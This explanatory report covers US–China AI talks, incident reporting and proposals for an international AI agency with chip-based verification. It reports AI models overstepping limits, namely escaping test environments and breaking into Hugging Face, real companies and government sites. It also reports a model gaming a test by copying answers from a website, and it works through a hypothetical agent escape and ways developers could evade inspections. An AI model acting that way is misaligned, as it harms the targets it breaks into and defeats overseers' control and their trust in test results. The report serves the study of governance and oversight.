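After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Chinese wording implies joint action, which goes further than the American commitment to talk.

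Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to maintain exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

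Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House announcement did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of, among other things, any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation.

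Linking the AI talks to trade has advantages. Bessent and He can reach their presidents, and they meet often for other reasons, so the AI talks may continue even when there is little to report. But the same officials also bargain over AI chips. On 16 November the American government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips and servers, including remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. If a dispute like this stopped the trade talks, it could stop the AI talks too.

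### Bessent's plan and the November session

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that in the dialogue "we also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", and he specified testing before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the speech. Bessent was describing a plan, so the speech is not evidence that the two governments had exchanged anything. He did not explain whether "best practices" meant general advice, such as the network of institutes publishes, or the tests themselves.

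Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both had confirmed the dialogue's next session for 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place as planned.

### What the governments said about human control

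The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is an understanding about military AI, which Bessent announced in a television interview on 20 November. He first said that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both statements.

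The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers only major operations and would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Both require only that a person be "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but automation bias makes the officer unlikely to reject it.

China's wording was broader and did not mention the military. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's description but does not confirm it. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

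*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to monitor, because a missile launched by a program looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

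The Lima affirmation of 2024 is narrower but has a clearer subject, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say it also includes an agreement to avoid putting AI into nuclear command systems. That goes further than the wording Asia Society gives, because it could also cover the warnings and advice behind the decision. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research center that takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on specific red lines instead.

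The UN General Assembly took up the same question in late 2025, when most voting countries supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution is not binding, so it leaves action to the governments that have nuclear weapons. It does make their conduct a subject of discussion for countries that would suffer from a nuclear war but have no say in starting one. The Lima affirmation comes from only two governments, but both have nuclear weapons and could act on it.

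### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research are safest for rivals to do together. They start from four risks:

1. The research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It may help a rival catch up or move ahead.
3. It may reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
4. It may give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both countries use.

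They then consider four kinds of work. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Kind of work | What makes sharing easier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Checking a known claim seldom improves a model | Inspectors may learn about a rival's hardware, and a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | They mostly record what both sides already know | A government may promote rules that favor its own companies |
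| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | General testing software reveals few secrets | A partner may tamper with it or use the computers to build something harmful |
| Tests of models | Tests for bias or false statements need no national secrets | Tests for dangerous abilities may reveal secrets and help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they do not advise against cooperation on the other two.

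The case for verification depends on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering a fact. If an inspector asks what data a company used to train a model, the answer may be a trade secret. But if the company has already named the data, the inspector only has to confirm this. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over one another's territory, similarly limits what they learn by allowing their aircraft to carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

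Either partner may still have built a way to cheat into the verification method, a problem that also troubled the designers of information barriers for warheads. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is probably easier for software than for a chip, which outsiders cannot copy and take apart for free.

Protocols include safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous, and rules for reporting incidents. These protocols involve little contact with the models, so there is less to steal or sabotage. The main danger is political, because governments and companies could use an AI protocol to gain a commercial advantage, as they have with international technical standards.

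Tests for dangerous abilities are much harder to share. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid may require detailed knowledge of a real grid. The tester's methods for drawing out a model's abilities may also be useful to a developer. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. Even without such methods, a rival who wants a model for cyberattacks could use the test to see which version is best at them.

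The analysis is most useful as a list of things to check. It does not rank the benefits of cooperation, which Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left for later work. The safest exchange may also be the least useful. A protocol consisting only of "test models before release" reveals nothing, but would not help anyone who already tests them. Several of the researchers also work for groups that promote international cooperation on AI, including the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the IDAIS meetings, but the paper discusses at length the reasons a government might refuse to cooperate.

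Bessent's plan falls between sharing protocols and sharing tests. The two governments could safely compare how long they test a model, who reviews the results and what score would delay a release. Exchanging the test questions or their best elicitation methods would be riskier. But the network of institutes already publishes general advice on elicitation, so American officials could discuss that advice without giving China anything new.

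### A hypothetical incident report

An AI incident that begins in one country can easily reach another. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If one entered a Chinese system, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that escapes through an unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program. The agent enters a Chinese port's computers and copies some data. The company discovers this and tells the American government, which decides to use the new channel. The table below divides a full report into eight fields.

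| Field in the report | How it helps China | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Times, and addresses of the port's computers | Engineers know which records to search and which machines to disconnect | How long the company took to notice |
| Traces, such as the agent's network addresses and digital fingerprints of its files | Other organizations can look for the same traces and block them | Part of what American monitoring can detect |
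| Cause: an accident during a test | Beijing has less reason to retaliate | An admission of fault |
| Whether the company has stopped the agent | China knows whether to expect further attacks | Possibly, that the company has lost control |
| The flaw in the file-transfer program | Engineers can repair it or switch the program off | Every American computer that still has the flaw |
| The model's name and test scores | Officials can judge what else it might do | How far ahead the company is |
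| The agent's instructions and tools | Developers can test their own agents for the same behavior | A recipe for setting an agent on someone else's network |
| How the company's safeguards failed | Developers with similar safeguards can repair them | A way around the safeguards on the company's other models |

The first four fields would do the most to protect the port and calm the two governments, and they reveal fairly little. The American government could send them within hours. It might hesitate to admit that the agent is still loose, but that is when China most needs the warning.

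The software flaw is the hardest field to decide on. China cannot fully protect its computers without knowing about the flaw, but Chinese intelligence could use the same knowledge against American computers. As with DNA screening, the usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the program's maker is told first. In the meantime, the American government could use the report to advise China to disconnect the program. A skilled attacker would know where to look even from this advice, so the American government would have to warn its own users at about the same time.

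The last three fields are closer to research than to emergency warning. Sharing the model's scores and the agent's tools could help a rival catch up, and sharing the account of the failed safeguards would give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The United States could withhold all three without leaving the port in danger. Later, the two countries might discuss a general lesson, such as the need to keep test agents off the open internet.

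China could check part of the report against the port's records. If the times and traces match, the Americans have told the truth about those. But the records may not show whether the intrusion was accidental, and a government that had ordered an attack would also want to call it an accident. Bucknall and colleagues prefer claims that both sides can verify, which is a good guide here because a report that starts with checkable facts gives the recipient some reason to believe its other claims.

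Governments have the least reason to report near misses. In the example, China would probably have found the intrusion eventually, so the US government loses little by reporting it. If the company had caught the agent just before it escaped, the government could have kept quiet and avoided embarrassment. Yet Chinese developers might learn as much about preventing escapes from a near miss as from an actual escape. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news articles, so they do not make up for unreported near misses.

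The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. If the company took three days to report the escape, a direct line between Washington and Beijing would save only minutes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident, so that their domestic reporting systems can work together. The two governments could start by requiring companies to immediately report a few clearly defined events, such as an agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission.

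## Proposals for an international AI agency on the nuclear model

A warning channel between the United States and China would help only those two governments, and only after something had gone wrong. Many researchers and executives want a standing international body to prevent accidents and misuse, and they often name the IAEA as a model. In 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested such an agency for *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

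*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress that parts of the model would fit AI poorly.

### The main designs

People who call for an AI agency often have different institutions in mind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possibilities by what each body would do. One was an assessment panel, which the UN has since created. The table shows the others.

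| | Inspection and standards | Joint safety research | Sharing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Writes safety standards, helps governments apply them and may check compliance | Gives leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models | Develops or obtains advanced AI for countries that lack it |
| Precedents | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries |
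| Main difficulty | Standards may fall behind the technology, and governments need a reason to join | Companies may refuse access, and the project may draw safety researchers away from them | The same model may help attackers, and recipients may lack trained staff and infrastructure |

Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that such an agency would have to inspect. The paper describes monitoring as something the body might do later.

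Ho and colleagues used the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean a laboratory for safety research, but some campaigners use it to mean an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build the most powerful models. CERN is a poor precedent for the campaigners' proposal because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an inspecting agency could develop in stages. The network of national AI institutes would first test models together and agree on safeguards. An International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centers. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic rules.

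That agreement would give governments a reason to join, much as the NPT offers help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accept inspection. It would also give great power to the few countries that control the chip supply. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, adds a joint training project led by the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. China would have little reason to see such a project as neutral.

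### China's proposed organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The government presented it mainly as a way to help developing countries share in AI. It therefore belongs with the proposals for spreading AI's benefits, although it could also coordinate rules.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, mentions the organization as a Chinese contribution and argues for a system centered on the United Nations. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the study, and its many contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Chinese state institutes. The study criticizes export controls and "technological blockades", which it says have not stopped AI from spreading.

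China has an interest in this argument. American restrictions limit its access to advanced chips, and an organization that treated access to AI as a shared good would make those restrictions harder to defend. Hosting it would also give China influence over countries that have no leading AI developers. However, many of those countries do fear being left behind, as they said at the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026.

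Sharing the benefits of a technology does not by itself prevent misuse. The IAEA pursues both aims by inspecting the nuclear material it helps countries obtain. An AI agency could pursue both by running a model itself and offering countries managed access to it. A country that wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers might not accept this.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

After a series of accidents, scientists made a more modest proposal: to isolate AI models. *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, describes several of the accidents. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies because a testing partner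 had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar case. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its test environment and copied the answers from a public website.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) makes three requests:

- Organizations that build, use or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, and should start by *airgapping* the models, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
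- Governments and experts should help set up an international body to standardize safe ways of giving models more access than that. The body would also record containment failures.
- Organizations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The body proposed in the letter would resemble the investigators who study plane crashes so that all airlines can learn from them. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, made the same comparison, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). He added that countries can share incident reports without adopting a single set of regulations. The letter does not ask for inspectors, limits on training or power to stop a release.

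About 400 scientists from 34 countries had signed the letter when it appeared on 13 October, and 499 had signed within a week. Most work at universities, and many study computer security. They know the subject well, but they would also benefit from the containment research they ask for. They have less reason than a company to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the scientists also wanted independent oversight of models and thought voluntary commitments insufficient. Neither point appears in the letter itself, though its demand for compulsory reporting implies some distrust of voluntary commitments. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in the same report that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the letter, is reported there as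 believing that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

LeCun's view is compatible with most of the letter, which says the accidents can be seen both as a lapse in ordinary security and as a reason to make models more predictable. The proposed body would help spread better engineering.

The demand for reporting has the stronger evidence. Two of the three companies that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked. Airgapping is a good rule for tests, but many customers want agents that can use the internet, and airgapping can't protect anyone from a criminal who runs a copy of a model at home.

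National law could achieve some of the same aims without a new organization. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, suggests that countries require developers to register advanced models, report incidents by a legal deadline and give independent auditors access to test environments as well as finished products. August audits AI systems for a living and would gain work from such a law, but her own experience supports the reporting requirement. A university's chatbot had opened students' personal records without needing them, and its engineers fixed the fault without recording it.

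### What the developers propose

In July 2026, 1,134 people who work for AI developers signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support, not a pause.

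In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI outlined three possible futures to his staff, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which cites an account in The Information. In one, an international agency modeled on the IAEA would inspect advanced AI. In another, the leading companies would merge their work in a body like CERN, an idea he linked to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the last, which he called terrible, one company would use self-improving AI to shut out all its competitors. He seemed to prefer the agency, but this is a secondhand account of a private conversation.

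OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which accepts limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model is doing.

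OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests to compare models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower numbers mean better predictions. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting the computing power used in training, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But scores are comparable only if every developer tests on the same text, scores it the same way, and keeps it out of the training data. Perplexity is also a poor guide to particular dangers, since two models that predict ordinary writing equally well may differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

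OpenAI has commercial reasons to want common standards. Anews reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as an argument for rules that bind everyone. A limit would also stop a rival from pulling far ahead, but it would let weaker companies catch up with OpenAI, so the proposal isn't simply a way to protect its lead.

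The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council in September for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, went much further in *Statement*. He called on every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. His demands rely on national governments, which could act without waiting for a new agency.

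### Counting operations instead of kilograms

The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a *significant quantity*, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and it cannot be copied the way an AI model can.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations in a *training run*, the process that produces a model. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

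1. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. The run takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the data center draws 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. That much power use is hard to hide for five months. A developer could use 10,000 chips instead, but the run would take almost four years.

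The chips are also hard to obtain secretly. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many steps in making them. By comparison, each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

The finished model, however, is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight chips may be enough to run it, although training it took more than 80,000 chips. If someone steals the file or the developer publishes it, anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

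An agency that counted chips could monitor the development of new models much better than the use of existing ones. This limitation matters most for misuse by criminals and terrorists, who would probably use a model someone else had developed. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable gap, because a stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material.

### What inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) matches each part of the IAEA's work to a possible check on chips. A register of chips would correspond to the accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring a data center's power use would correspond to environmental sampling. The second comparison overstates what power monitoring can reveal, since a speck of highly enriched uranium shows what a plant has produced, while high power use shows only that machines are running.

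| Method | What it could confirm | What it would miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing | Ordinary bookkeeping, but it needs cooperation from makers and buyers |
| Power monitoring | That a large data center is busy | Whether it is training a model or answering customers | Meters exist; reading activity from them is less certain |
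| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are present and nobody has tampered with them | Undeclared sites, and software unless inspectors get access to it | Already in use for export controls |
| Monitoring in the chip or network | Whether the work fits what the developer declared | Work on unmonitored chips | Mostly designs and prototypes |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run produced a particular model | Runs that the developer never declared | Research |

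*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Inspectors can also examine a data center by video, which is less intrusive once the equipment is in place. A newer idea is to demand at short notice that a buyer send back particular chips, which a buyer who had passed them on could not do. The study proposes testing such methods on American export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

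Belfield describes a check that reveals even less about a company's work. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer doesn't arrive in time, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing.

Engineers could check the content of the work by putting monitoring devices inside chips or in sealed cases around them, but these devices would arouse the same mutual suspicion as the information barriers for warheads. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore builds on methods that observe the network outside the chips. A *fingerprint* here is a short code computed from data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. An inspector could keep the codes and later use them to check that the records a company shows are the original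 ones.

A *proof of training* uses the same idea. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each version. Afterward the inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that it produces the next saved version.

For example, a developer might divide a run into 1,000 intervals and lie about 100 of them. If the inspector repeats 30, the chance of catching a lie is about 96 percent, but it falls to about 26 percent if the developer lies about only 10. Repeating 30 intervals would occupy all 100,000 chips in the earlier example for more than four days, so thorough checking would take a lot of computing time. Small differences between chips can also change the results slightly, so the inspector needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

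Inspectors would still have to show that the developer had declared everything. They could do this by accounting for the chips' time, as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days. If the developer can explain only 2.9 million, the missing 100,000 are enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 1 percent of the large training run above, but it exceeds several proposed limits for dangerous models.

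A developer could also keep a small secret cluster for forbidden research and use the results in a permitted run on monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this tactic and suggests that inspectors check declared training runs for unfamiliar methods. It also considers scanning all user prompts and model responses for signs of forbidden research. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and companies and their customers would have good reasons to refuse.

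Combining detection methods is more promising than perfecting any one of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a system that gathers chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors, cameras and technical devices can check one another. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. Such a system would probably detect a training run with 100,000 chips even if several of the methods were unreliable, but it is weak at detecting a cluster of a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

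### Where to set the limit

Most treaty proposals would regulate models whose training exceeds a set number of operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists suggested limits of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed all of them. Two of the proposals would reserve models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations for an international laboratory.

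Better algorithms make any fixed limit less useful over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms account for all of this, the number of operations needed today (N) shrinks after t years to:

N × 10^(−t ÷ 2)

A model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would need only 5 × 10²⁴ after four years. A developer could then train it in the same 145 days with 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. If the legal limit were 10²⁶ operations, training an equally capable model would fall below it after about 17 months.

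An agency can raise or lower the limit, depending on its purpose. Belfield expects limits to rise so that they cover only the few most advanced models. Limits would have to fall to keep covering every model above a fixed level of danger, and the agency would have to inspect more and more companies. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise limits every year or even every couple of months. Diplomats would find either pace difficult if every member had to agree.

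Supporters answer that a limit on operations is only a first filter. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for a group that aims to reduce the risk of human extinction, propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above the limit. The institutes could halt development if they judged the risk unacceptable. A poorly chosen limit would waste some of the auditors' time or let a few models through without an audit, but it would not be the only test of which models were too dangerous.

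This shifts much of the disagreement to the tests. A model that fails a well-designed test of knowledge about dangerous biology probably can't help much with a biological weapon, but one that passes may still be of little use in a laboratory. One researcher in the review, Righetti, suggests experiments that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomized trial with people who have no expertise. The 2026 trial with novices came close to this, but its results were too uncertain to settle the question. Some campaigners would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe, a stricter requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet.

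### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of devices, while AI is useful throughout the economy. They add that code is intangible, that AI changes faster than institutions do, and that no event has convinced governments of AI's danger as Hiroshima convinced them of the bomb's. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers ideas about deterrence and lessons from past mistakes, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI agency would work.

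Turning to hardware only partly answers the objection about code. Some of the studies in Hatz's review argue that inspectors can manage the problem if they concentrate on chips and develop their methods in advance. Others note that chips give off no radiation and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a finished model. The disagreement depends largely on which danger the agency should prevent. Hardware checks suit an agreement between states about very large new models but do much less against criminals with old ones.

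Private ownership is another problem, because AI companies treat their methods as trade secrets. But the IAEA also inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because their governments have agreed to it. An AI treaty could work the same way, and Belfield thinks it would need to cover only five to 10 very large companies. However, those companies may have great influence over the governments meant to regulate them.

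States that believe they are in a race may refuse to slow down, no matter how much inspectors can see. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing is the more dangerous choice, because a country may lose the race, provoke a war or build something that no country can control. They also say that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rivals could disagree widely about who is ahead.

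The verification needed for an agreement not to build superintelligence depends on how likely governments think a loss of control is. A government that thinks superintelligence would probably escape control gains nothing by cheating, so even weak inspections might be enough. One that expects to keep control may expect a decisive advantage from building it and cheat unless it is almost certain to be caught. Experts disagree widely about this risk, and political leaders probably do too, so an agreement may require either much better verification or a much broader consensus about the danger.

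Another objection to a single international laboratory is that whoever directed it could gain enormous influence if no other institution could legally build the strongest AI. Gromyko raised a similar objection in 1948 to the international authority that grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Belfield answers that such models will soon cost so much that only the richest companies and states can train them, so a joint project among allies would be more legitimate than the realistic alternatives. That may be right if costs keep rising, but if better algorithms make powerful models cheap, the laboratory would have to suppress many small competitors to keep its monopoly.

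A shared laboratory could also leak secrets. In a study included in Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the American bomb project to argue that even wartime security would not keep key ideas from rivals for long. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels, which is meant to stop organized criminals and disloyal employees. The highest levels are meant to resist governments.

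The laboratory could reduce this risk by doing only safety research. Visiting scientists could test models on its computers without taking copies away. They would still learn something about how the models work, much as visitors to a weapons laboratory do. Companies also might not lend their best models. The safest CERN for AI would probably study models somewhat behind the most advanced ones.

### American and Chinese resistance

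More than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described the appeal as unlikely to succeed, largely because of American opposition. The Trump administration had complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or reflected the influence of Chinese companies. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talks, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI, none of which limits what a developer may train.

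At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. They can require this of companies that sell to their citizens, but most leading developers are in the United States and China.

The Trump administration blocked American companies from voluntarily giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October. An international agency would also need the US government's permission unless the United States ratified a treaty guaranteeing access.

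China speaks more favorably of international governance, but it has not offered to place its most advanced models under binding foreign control. Its published initiatives contain principles and plans for technical supervision and cooperation, but no limit on training and no right for foreign inspectors to enter data centers. China's call for a UN-centered system therefore does not mean it would accept an agency with strong powers.

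China would also have its own objection to a limit based on chips. If the United States already had the most capable models when the limit took effect, the agreement could preserve its lead. One study in Hatz's review attributes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to a similar suspicion. It argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb.

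The United States and China could have a similar shared interest in keeping powerful AI from criminals and terrorists. That makes compulsory incident reports and common security standards easier to negotiate than a limit on training. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an intermediate step with other G7 governments, a technology stability board that would evaluate models. China is not in the G7, so the board would not cover Chinese developers unless the members invited China to join.
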